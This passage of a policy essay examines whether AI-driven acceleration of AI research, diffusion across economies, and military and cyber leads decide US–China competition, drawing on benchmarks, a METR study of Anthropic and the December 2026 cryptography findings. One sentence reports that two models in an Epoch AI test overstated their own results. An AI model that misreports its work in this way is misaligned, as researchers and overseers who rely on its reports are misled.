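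Now suppose that a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and that AI does all its research. A discovery doubles software efficiency, so the laboratory can run roughly twice as much AI research on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles:

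time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 0.5, for example, the laboratory needs four times as much effort for the next doubling but works only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
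|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 25 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 3 years |

When *r* exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any more hardware until software approaches some limit on its efficiency. Small differences in *r* matter a great deal, but nobody can measure it well. No laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI, so economists infer *r* from how fast software improved in the past as more people worked on it. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top about 0.6 times as long, so the range is too wide to show whether progress would accelerate.

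Cunningham and colleagues approach the question by estimating how much AI contributes to research today. They call acceleration self-sustaining when software improves faster as it gets better, with people and chips held constant. Past studies found that this does not happen unless better software also adds to the research effort. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that, in Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effective research effort must rise by about 17 per cent for every point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise at about 9 per cent, based on speedups that laboratories have reported. If the threshold is 1, today's feedback is about 0.6. This figure plays the same part as *r*, but isn't quite the same because people still do some of the research. On this estimate, AI makes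 research faster, but not by enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

### Scarce chips and slow experiments

The usual objection to the feedback loop is that researchers spend much of their time waiting. Testing an idea requires training a model with it, which takes chips. Without more chips, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for their turn to use them. Some experiments also take a long time regardless of the number of chips, because each step of training depends on the one before. Chips and waiting time would then be the weak links in AI research, as slow tasks are in the wider economy.

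Those who expect acceleration reply that a good researcher needs fewer experiments. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) call this ability research taste and divide it into choosing a problem and choosing how to approach it. They argue that taste "acts as a compute efficiency multiplier" because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this claim. They wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing text on which to train a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert or model could design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each had 40 hours on a single chip and could run one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how long each model took to match the best expert on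 a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Each Opus run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled every three months. Because the experiments ran one after another, each doubling means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. This answers both parts of the objection, at least for small experiments.

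These tasks probably overstate how well the models would do at frontier research. Scoring a result usually took under ten minutes, whereas a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether a method works in a large model. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how quickly they got there, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The models' speed at reaching good answers has thus improved much more than the quality of their final answers. For a laboratory trying to go beyond what anyone has done, the slower trend in quality may be the better guide.

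Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 model-written solutions for originality and found that none contained a component new to the research literature. They take this as a sign that progress may slow once it requires new ideas. But the experts' solutions contained nothing new either, so the tasks may have left too little room for invention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a more direct test, in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method.

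Jaffe and Sherburn did not test how well models choose which problems to work on. That skill is hard to score because experienced researchers disagree about which choices are best. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's preferred choice only 77 per cent of the time.

AI looks more original in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people have written. But a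 mathematician or a computer can check a proof without running an experiment, while researchers have to test a new training method in a large model. AI research may therefore automate more slowly than mathematics did, even if the models are equally inventive in both.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate what would follow if their trend held for frontier research. In one forecasting model, the chance that better taste alone would make progress keep accelerating rises from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moves from 2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations. They also add taste to the model of Cunningham and colleagues and find that progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself under most of the assumptions those economists consider plausible.

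That result depends on having almost no people involved. If human researchers still accounted for a third of the laboratory's research spending, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 per cent. Frontier laboratories probably spend more than that on experiments. METR (2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The research therefore still needs people, although AI does more of it with each new model.

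### How much faster one laboratory has become

Tests of models give only indirect evidence of what happens inside a laboratory. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team examined unreleased models' results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that extra computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

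The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which treat a doubling due to AI as a threshold, but it is much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

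Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic's research speed has at least doubled, and that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on *r*. Research gets faster when AI takes over part of a laboratory's work, whatever the value of *r*, but *r* determines whether the pace then keeps rising or levels off. With *r* below 1, Anthropic could work at twice its old speed for years without accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But diminishing returns might not show within a year of such a change, and a second study in late 2027 would be much more informative than the first.

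### When AI does the engineers' work

Jeffrey Ding has always assumed that general-purpose technologies keep improving, so faster progress at the frontier would not by itself challenge his argument. AI that installs itself would be a bigger challenge, because he explains national differences in diffusion mainly by the supply of ordinary engineers. He gave The Wire China the example of Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and became an expert in managing automation at a logistics warehouse. In Ding's view, the country better prepared for AI is the one that can train more people like Yuan. If an AI system could do most of Yuan's job, a country would need fewer such people, and a lead in training them would be worth less.

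AI can already do some of the technical part. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100. But a firm adopting AI seldom starts with a working program and a clear way to score it. Someone in Yuan's position has to find out why a packing line keeps stopping, decide which jobs are worth automating and persuade the night shift to use the new system. *Recursive self-improvement*, a set of personal notes on AI news, mentions that OpenAI has created a company to place human engineers inside its clients' organisations. OpenAI probably wouldn't pay for this if its models could already do the whole job, although some clients may prefer to deal with a person.

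Ding has considered whether the necessary skills will change. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said that countries might need to foster creativity and knowledge of the humanities as well as engineering, and that adopting AI agents might become "more of just an effective communication exercise". He defended his emphasis on engineers by pointing out that engineering disciplines standardise good practice, which makes a technology easier for everyone else to use.

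This concession weakens Ding's theory more than he seems to realise. If a manager could adopt AI by describing clearly what a department needs, his count of universities with AI researchers would be a poor guide to which country will adopt it fastest. General education, competent management and firms with a reason to change would matter more. The core of his theory would survive, because diffusion could still decide which country gains most, but he would need a new explanation of why some countries diffuse technology well. His prediction for the present rivalry would also be weaker, because on his own figures China has fewer universities able to train ordinary AI engineers and so would gain more than the United States from AI that did their work.

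In Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen take this further, asking whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, "turning its own self-replication into the crucial driver of diffusion". A firm that wanted a hundred more electricians in 1910 had to wait for people to learn the trade, but with an AI able to do an engineer's work, a firm could start a hundred copies at once. Those copies could install AI in other departments or firms. Diffusion would then accelerate, much as research does when *r* exceeds 1.

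Ding's reply to the reviewers does not address their question. Part of the answer is that only the software can be copied, and each copy needs chips and electricity. A country short of either would eventually run out of AI engineers too, though much later than human ones. The copies also cannot authorize themselves to open a hospital's records or close a branch office. AI might therefore spread itself quickly through work done in software, such as accounting or customer support, and slowly wherever somebody has to sign off on the result.

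### The two countries with a technology that keeps improving

The example of countries A and B shows how these differences interact. By year 20, A, the inventor, had converted 20 per cent of its economy, and B, the faster adopter, had converted 45 per cent. Every converted sector gained a fixed 20 per cent, so B's economy as a whole gained 9 per cent and A's gained 4 per cent.

If the gain in A's converted sectors doubles every five years as A improves the technology, it rises from 20 to 320 per cent by year 20. Those sectors then make up 20 per cent of A's economy. B's result depends on how long B takes to copy each improvement.

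| B's delay in copying A's improvements | A's gain by year 20 | B's gain by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| B never copies them | 64% | 9% |
| Ten years | 64% | 36% |
| Five years | 64% | 72% |
| One year | 64% | 125% |

If B can't copy the improvements, A wins easily, and racing to the frontier makes sense even for a country that is poor at diffusion. If B copies them after a year, B wins by far more than before, because its greater reach now multiplies a much better technology. The two countries tie when the delay is just under six years. Rapid improvement therefore breaks the historical pattern only when imitation is slow compared with improvement.

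With these shares of the economy, B stays ahead as long as its delay is shorter than about 1.2 doublings of A's technology, so the faster A improves, the less delay B can tolerate. When a doubling takes five years, B can be almost six years late and still lead. If a doubling took one year, the limit would be 14 months, and if it took three months, about three and a half months. A lag that hardly mattered with electricity could become decisive if AI research sped itself up enough.

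The result changes again if AI can do engineers' work. Suppose that from year 10 it lets A convert its economy at 3 per cent a year, as fast as B. By year 20, A has converted 40 per cent of its economy and gained 128 per cent. B, copying with a one-year delay, has still gained 125 per cent, so A finishes narrowly ahead. B no longer adopts faster than A, so it has little left to offset its delay and must copy within about ten months to stay ahead. The case for being first therefore grows stronger as AI removes national differences in the ability to adopt it.

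These figures are much too high to be forecasts, since the slowest tasks would hold down productivity in both countries. The example also assumes that once a sector has converted, it benefits from each improvement without further changes. That is reasonable if a hospital rents a model over the internet and the provider later replaces it with a better one. It is less reasonable if the hospital must reorganise again before the better model is useful, in which case B's ability to reorganise quickly would matter more.

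### The lag between leaders and followers

Followers in AI are much closer to the leaders than the example requires. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Dan Wang's estimate for Chinese laboratories is longer, at six to nine months, but still well within the 14-month lag that the example allows B if the technology's economic value doubled every year. Productivity figures so far don't suggest that its value is doubling nearly that fast.

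Raschka worked from benchmark scores, which may make followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The same lag in months also leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If ability doubles every year, a follower three months behind has a model about 84 per cent as good as the leader's. If it doubles every three months, the same follower's model is half as good. When the leader doubles its pace, a follower must halve its lag to stay equally close.

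Laboratories seem to think that information about their methods would help followers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company may overestimate the value of its secrets, and it has other reasons to keep them. Still, earlier AI research spread partly because laboratories published much of it, and a follower that has to rediscover each method will probably take longer than one that can read about it.

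Ding told ChinaTalk that general-purpose technologies are not like pharmaceutical secrets, and the short lag supports him so far. British machinery also got past export bans, but French manufacturers then struggled to find people who could install and repair it. Running a stolen or downloaded model takes much less local skill, especially if the model can help. In this respect AI is easier to imitate than any technology in Ding's history.

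Followers can also build feedback loops of their own. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a set of tests that researchers in Shenzhen built to help AI write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. A kernel is a small program that controls how a chip carries out a calculation. Better kernels get more work out of the chips China can buy despite American export controls, which helps with the shortage of computing power that holds its laboratories back. Clark expects AscendGYM to help China pursue its own form of self-improving AI. But a set of tests is a modest step, and Chinese laboratories would still run their loop on much less computing power than American ones.

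### Models that never leave the laboratory

Raschka's three-month lag is measured against the best model on sale. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies permanently. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts give some idea of what such a model can do. The true lag is therefore longer than three months, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

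Secrecy makes AI models harder to copy. Rivals cannot download a model that its owner has not released, or distil one without access to its answers. If American laboratories stopped selling access to their best models, Chinese developers would have to rely more on their own research, on spies or on recruiting people who knew the methods.

But secrecy also keeps the model out of the leader's own economy. In the example, B's delay grows, while A's hospitals and factories keep using last year's version. A gains from the hidden model only through what the laboratory does with it. The laboratory might use it to design a better model and sell that one, but followers could then start copying again. Or it might design a drug or a battery, and A's firms would profit until rivals imitated the product. This is close to leading-sector theory, with one laboratory in place of an industry.

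A laboratory could keep its model secret and still transform the economy if it sold the model's work instead of access to the model. It might run an insurer or an engineering firm staffed almost entirely by AI and take customers from companies with weaker systems. AI would then spread through the economy as existing firms lost business to the laboratory's firms, without the existing firms having to learn how to use it. No laboratory does this on a national scale, and competition authorities would presumably object if one tried. Still, this is the clearest way for an inventor to turn a secret model into lasting economic leadership.

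Companies now seem reluctant to release models more because of safety than rivalry, but commercial pressure pushes them toward release. A company that holds back its best model loses customers to any competitor that releases its own. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, though it also said that it might slow down or hold back. If the safety problems prove solvable, the gap between unreleased and public models could close within months. If they don't, both countries may have to run their economies on models well below the frontier, and skill at diffusion would matter more.

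### What Ding says about self-improving AI

Ding said in The New Bazaar in December 2024 that the main objection he heard from the American national security community was that AI might undergo a "fast takeoff". In this scenario, AI systems would build better AI systems until their owner had a hundred million programmers who could carry out cyberattacks and bring some decisive military advantage. He agreed that this is far from his theory and said it was reasonable to think recursive improvement might make AI different. He still expected AI to take a long time to spread, because people would have to monitor the systems, deploy them and reorganise work around them.

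Ding did not claim to have refuted the objection. "We're all just kind of monkeys throwing darts at the wall," he said. Forecasters use the term "outside view" for reasoning that starts from how similar cases turned out, and "inside view" for reasoning that starts from the details of the current case. Ding takes the outside view and thinks people close to the frontier laboratories take the inside view. He wants policymakers to use both, and told ChinaTalk in 2023 that the balance had tilted too far towards the inside view. As evidence, he cited a 2018 Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 3 per cent of firms used machine learning.

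It is sensible to ask for a mixture of the outside and inside views, but that leaves open how much weight each should get. The outside view is weakest on the point in dispute, since none of the technologies in Ding's history could do research. The people who hold the inside view mostly work at or near the companies they are judging, and much of their evidence is secret. Some of what Ding discussed as conjecture in 2024 can now be measured. The historical record offers no close comparison for a laboratory that works at even 1.4 times its old pace.

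Ding's reasons for expecting delay also apply more to the wider economy than to an AI laboratory. A hospital has to satisfy patients, doctors and regulators before it changes how it works, but an AI company that wants to automate its own research has to reorganise only itself, and its staff already know the technology better than anyone. The feedback loop could therefore happen inside a few AI companies while most firms were still learning to use the previous model. Whether this would make a country powerful before its economy had changed depends on what a few very capable systems can do without wide adoption, especially in war and espionage.

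## Whether military and cyber advantage follows the same rule

Jeffrey Ding's theory is about economic growth, while many supporters of an AI race care more about security. Ding accepts that innovation may matter more for military power. But he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to supply it to all its branches, so diffusion may matter in war too.

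An early lead in AI might help a country in a conflict, last for years, or decide who wins. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Advocates of an AI megaproject hope for a decisive strategic advantage, which requires a lead that decides who wins. Such a lead is much harder to show than one that helps.

### The atomic bomb and electricity

The atomic bomb is the best example of a technology that mattered as soon as one country had it. The United States dropped two bombs in August 1945 and Japan surrendered within days, though historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The attacks required only a few aircrews, and the rest of the American forces did not have to change how they worked.

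The American nuclear monopoly lasted only until 1949, and it did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), the arms race that followed put the United States in more danger than ever before. President Kennedy put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even".

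Electricity never gave one country a comparable advantage all at once. Armed forces gained from it through many separate uses, most of them minor, and no country won a war because it had the first dynamo. AI would resemble the bomb if one very capable system could, for example, shut down an enemy's air defences, and electricity if most of its value came from slightly better supply, maintenance, intelligence and planning in every unit. It could also resemble the bomb in some uses and electricity in others.

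### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, expect AI to affect military power much as electricity did. They define a general-purpose military transformation as the long process by which a general-purpose technology makes armed forces more effective. In such a transformation, the technology produces many different military innovations, raises the output of the industries that supply the forces, and has its largest effects only after decades. Nuclear fission, by contrast, had few military uses, although one of them transformed strategy.

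The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870, and other countries soon bought their own. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns together from a central position, using electrical instruments. Radio let admirals direct ships they could not see. Few people had foreseen these uses. Writers of the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy armies, and as late as 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

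Even useful devices took a long time to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had radio by 1900, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to make it part of normal operations. Captains had been used to making their own decisions at sea, and many saw radio as a way for officials on land to give them orders.

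Ding and Dafoe also credit cheap electricity with much of the growth in arms production. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Electricity certainly helped, but these figures don't show how much, because a government buying every aeroplane it could get would have greatly raised output anyway.

Their main prediction is that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, which makes Russia an early innovator. The Russian army also trained scientists and bought a great deal of electrical equipment. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts, which the war cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of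 the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their radio orders properly, so the Germans could follow them. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so general backwardness could explain this. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which were new at the same time but had few uses outside the military. Russia had 18 before the war, some as good as any foreign ones, so its navy could handle a difficult new technology that did not need a whole industry behind it. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because submarines ran partly on electricity, and Russia relied on Germany for their engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can't support a general theory.

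Ding and Dafoe predict that analysts of military AI will turn out to have focused too much on autonomous weapons and too little on communications, logistics, intelligence and the productivity of arms factories. They expect militaries with access to many competent AI engineers to do better than those with a few exceptional ones. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects, like its economic ones, might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe disagree with Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who had suggested that commercial technology would spread quickly to weaker militaries and narrow their gap with stronger ones.

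These predictions are about a military's overall effectiveness, but a country can lose a war because it lacks one specific capability. Aircraft are not a general-purpose technology by Ding and Dafoe's criteria, yet no country could have fought the Second World War successfully without them. Even if Ding and Dafoe are right about AI in general, one particular use of it could still matter early.

### Prussia's rifle

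A narrow invention can also spread slowly. In December 1840 the Prussian army adopted Johann Nicolaus von Dreyse's needle gun, a rifle that soldiers loaded from the rear instead of ramming a cartridge down the barrel. Its infantry was not fully equipped until 1866, when it had 270,000 of the rifles, according to Wikipedia's *Dreyse needle gun*. Manufacturers could not mass-produce the gun until steel barrels became available in the early 1860s.

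Prussia's rifle let a soldier fire five shots, even lying down, in the time an Austrian took to reload once. Sager, in *Back to the Drawing Board*, calls the gun decisive in Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866. Prussia's slow changeover did it little harm because its rivals were even slower. They could have seen the gun in action from 1848, when Prussian troops used it against revolutionaries, but Austria still went to war in 1866 with muzzle-loaders.

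France adopted the Chassepot, a rifle with more than twice the range of Prussia's, in the same year that Prussia defeated Austria. Prussia and its German allies still won when they invaded France in 1870, because they had better artillery and mobilised faster, which Ding and Dafoe credit partly to the telegraph. A superior rifle had helped Prussia greatly against Austria, but in the war with France, Prussia's effective use of the telegraph, a general-purpose technology, probably counted for more.

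The twenty-six years are a poor guide to software, because Prussia had to make every rifle, while an army with enough chips can copy an AI model to all its headquarters in a day. The army would still have to train officers to use the model and decide which orders the model could give. The rifle is a better comparison for drones, which factories must build one at a time.

### Where a narrow lead could matter at once

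Cyber operations and codebreaking need far fewer people than re-equipping an army. For example, Ding and Dafoe describe how British codebreakers in the First World War read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which proposed a German alliance with Mexico against the United States. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Germany also had a strong electrical industry, so Britain's advantage came largely from a small, secret team. However, the team depended on widespread radio and telegraph networks for messages to read.

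Similarly, a single team with very capable AI might be able to attack thousands of targets while the rest of the country's forces carried on as before. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of attacks using frontier AI and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). These are forecasts, some from companies that sell security products, and they concern criminals as well as states. They give more support to the claim that advanced AI helps attackers than to the claim that one country will stay ahead.

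How much an attacker gains also depends on the defender. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). A hospital that has updated its software is harder to break into, however good the attacker's model is. A country that spreads ordinary security improvements well therefore reduces the value of its rival's lead in AI.

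In weapons design, a narrow lead would usually take longer to matter, because armed forces have to acquire a new weapon in quantity and learn to use it, as the coalition did with its guided bombs before the 1991 Gulf War. The exception would be a weapon so destructive that a handful would be enough. The atomic bomb was such a weapon, but nobody has shown that AI is about to produce another.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

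Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that outsiders should find too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They had already told the American government. The companies did not publish their methods, name the algorithms or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

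The public does not know whether the findings merely weaken the affected systems or break them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, called the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought it would remain "the domain of national security".

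This is the best recent evidence that a lead in frontier AI can help a state before AI has changed its economy. Two companies with unreleased models found weaknesses that any intelligence service would want to know about, and the discovery didn't depend on factories or hospitals adopting AI first. The advantage is still only potential, since nobody has reported a government using the weaknesses to read a rival's messages.

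The findings give less reason to expect such a lead to last. If two companies could make discoveries of this kind independently, a third probably can, and the two companies themselves wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses or how far apart in time, so outsiders can't calculate the head start. Both are American and have similar resources, so they are a weak guide to what China can do. If Dan Wang's estimate of their lag is right, Chinese laboratories might make similar discoveries during 2027, or later if the unreleased American models are further ahead than that estimate allows.

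An attacker's advantage lasts until defenders have replaced their weak systems, so ending it depends on diffusion. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the American government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. They have to list every place where they use the older algorithms, install new ones and decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An executive order had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish their own changeover in the first half of 2027, which suggests that a technology company can move faster than a government.

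Martin reports Whitehouse's estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. People who use large online services get it through automatic updates. The remaining systems are likely to be harder to change, because many organisations that run essential services lack the money or staff. Replacing old systems cannot protect data that a rival has already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If a diplomatic cable sent today must stay secret for ten years, a rival that copies it now and learns to read it in the eighth year still benefits, even if the embassy changes its systems tomorrow.

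The timing was fairly lucky for defenders. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described earlier findings that affected no system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said that month that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already changing its algorithms. The same discoveries would have been far more dangerous ten years earlier, when no replacement standards existed, and they would be more dangerous now if AI undermined the replacements. Otto reports that Anthropic published separate research in the same week that slightly reduced its confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but Anthropic found no practical way to break them.

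### Whether a lead could decide a conflict

Reading a rival's messages is very useful, but it seldom wins a war by itself. Claims that AI could do so usually assume a more powerful capability. The AI Frontiers article considers a superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, for example through cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently keep the kind of dominance the United States had after the Soviet Union collapsed.

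No historical case comes close to showing this. The bomb ended a war against a country that was already losing and had no bomb of its own, whereas both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. If an attack disabled 99 per cent of the 400 warheads a country could launch, the remaining four could still destroy four cities. An attacker would have to be almost certain of disabling them all, without being able to rehearse against the real systems. AI research that accelerated itself might produce a large enough gap in ability, but the evidence for that is about how fast laboratories work and is of little help in judging whether an attacker could disable missiles in submarines.

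Eric Schmidt and his co-authors warned that rivals might sabotage an American rush to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers suggests that China might do so with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. These sites and their power supplies are hard to hide, so China could probably find them. Beijing would have a stronger reason to strike early if Washington argued convincingly that the American lead would be decisive.

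## What the diffusion argument implies for megaprojects, export controls and skills

Jeffrey Ding thinks Washington is preparing for the wrong kind of AI race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he says that national security circles expect a sprint that ends when one country builds artificial general intelligence, while he expects a "diffusion marathon". He had already set out most of the reasoning in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024). In his view, lasting economic advantage comes from using AI widely, which depends on ordinary engineers and on links between universities, laboratories and firms. A megaproject and the effort to keep its results secret draw money and attention away from both, so a government that puts the megaproject first has the wrong priority.

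### Does a country have to choose?

History supports the claim that national power comes from using a technology widely fairly well for economic growth, and less well for codebreaking or cyberattacks. For AI, the claim also depends on how easily rivals can copy new models. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat this as one of the main questions for American strategy in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted by Kritik Bakış. If copying is hard, they would put more effort into protecting the resources and know-how behind the best models.

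Copying AI advances has been easy so far. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but its release in September 2024 proved that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chips have lasted for decades, because these depend on factories and skills that nobody can download.

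The claim about skills is less secure, since AI may take over part of the engineers' work. But the weakest part of the argument is the claim that a megaproject uses up resources that adoption needs. Stargate's investors would not have given their $500 billion to community colleges if they had decided against building data centres. Adoption policy also costs much less. Training 100,000 people at $20,000 each would cost $2 billion, or 0.4 per cent of Stargate's planned investment.

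The conflict is more serious when the government pays, or when it decides who gets scarce equipment. Under the "DX rating" the USCC proposed, for example, a hospital group that ordered the same chips as the government would have to wait.

Ding sees a role for research as well as diffusion. He writes in *The Innovation Fallacy* that better laboratories and more research spending would indirectly help AI to spread. He said in his Senate testimony that a country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without the practical knowledge of the people who developed them. Both points favour some frontier research at home. Hao Chen, whose work stresses diffusion as much as Ding's does, told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that breakthroughs in frontier models were arguably the most important upstream factor.

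The remaining constraint is officials' attention, which is probably scarcer than money. Ding told the senators that their own committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption", a word count like the one he gave the USCC. The count proves little, because a report on that subject was bound to talk about innovation. Still, senior officials can follow only a few issues closely, and a race against China is easier to follow than a training college's budget. Ding's argument is stronger as a complaint about priorities than as a case against frontier research.

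### Sharing a megaproject's computers

A megaproject might help adoption, because the chips that train a model can usually also run it for customers. If a national programme spent four months of each year on training and rented out its chips for the other eight, two-thirds of its computing time would go to hospitals, factories and other users. Its power stations and grid connections would stay useful long after its chips were obsolete.

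Whether the programme would share so much depends on why the government built it. A government that feared losing the race would always want to start on the next model, so users might get only the older chips. The kind of project Leopold Aschenbrenner expected, with a core team at a secure site, would be particularly hard to open to outside customers. A private venture such as Stargate has more reason to sell computing time, since its investors want their money back. A megaproject's secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for diffusion than its size. Congress could make public funding conditional on renting out part of the capacity, but this would probably mean giving up some security.

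### Chip export controls

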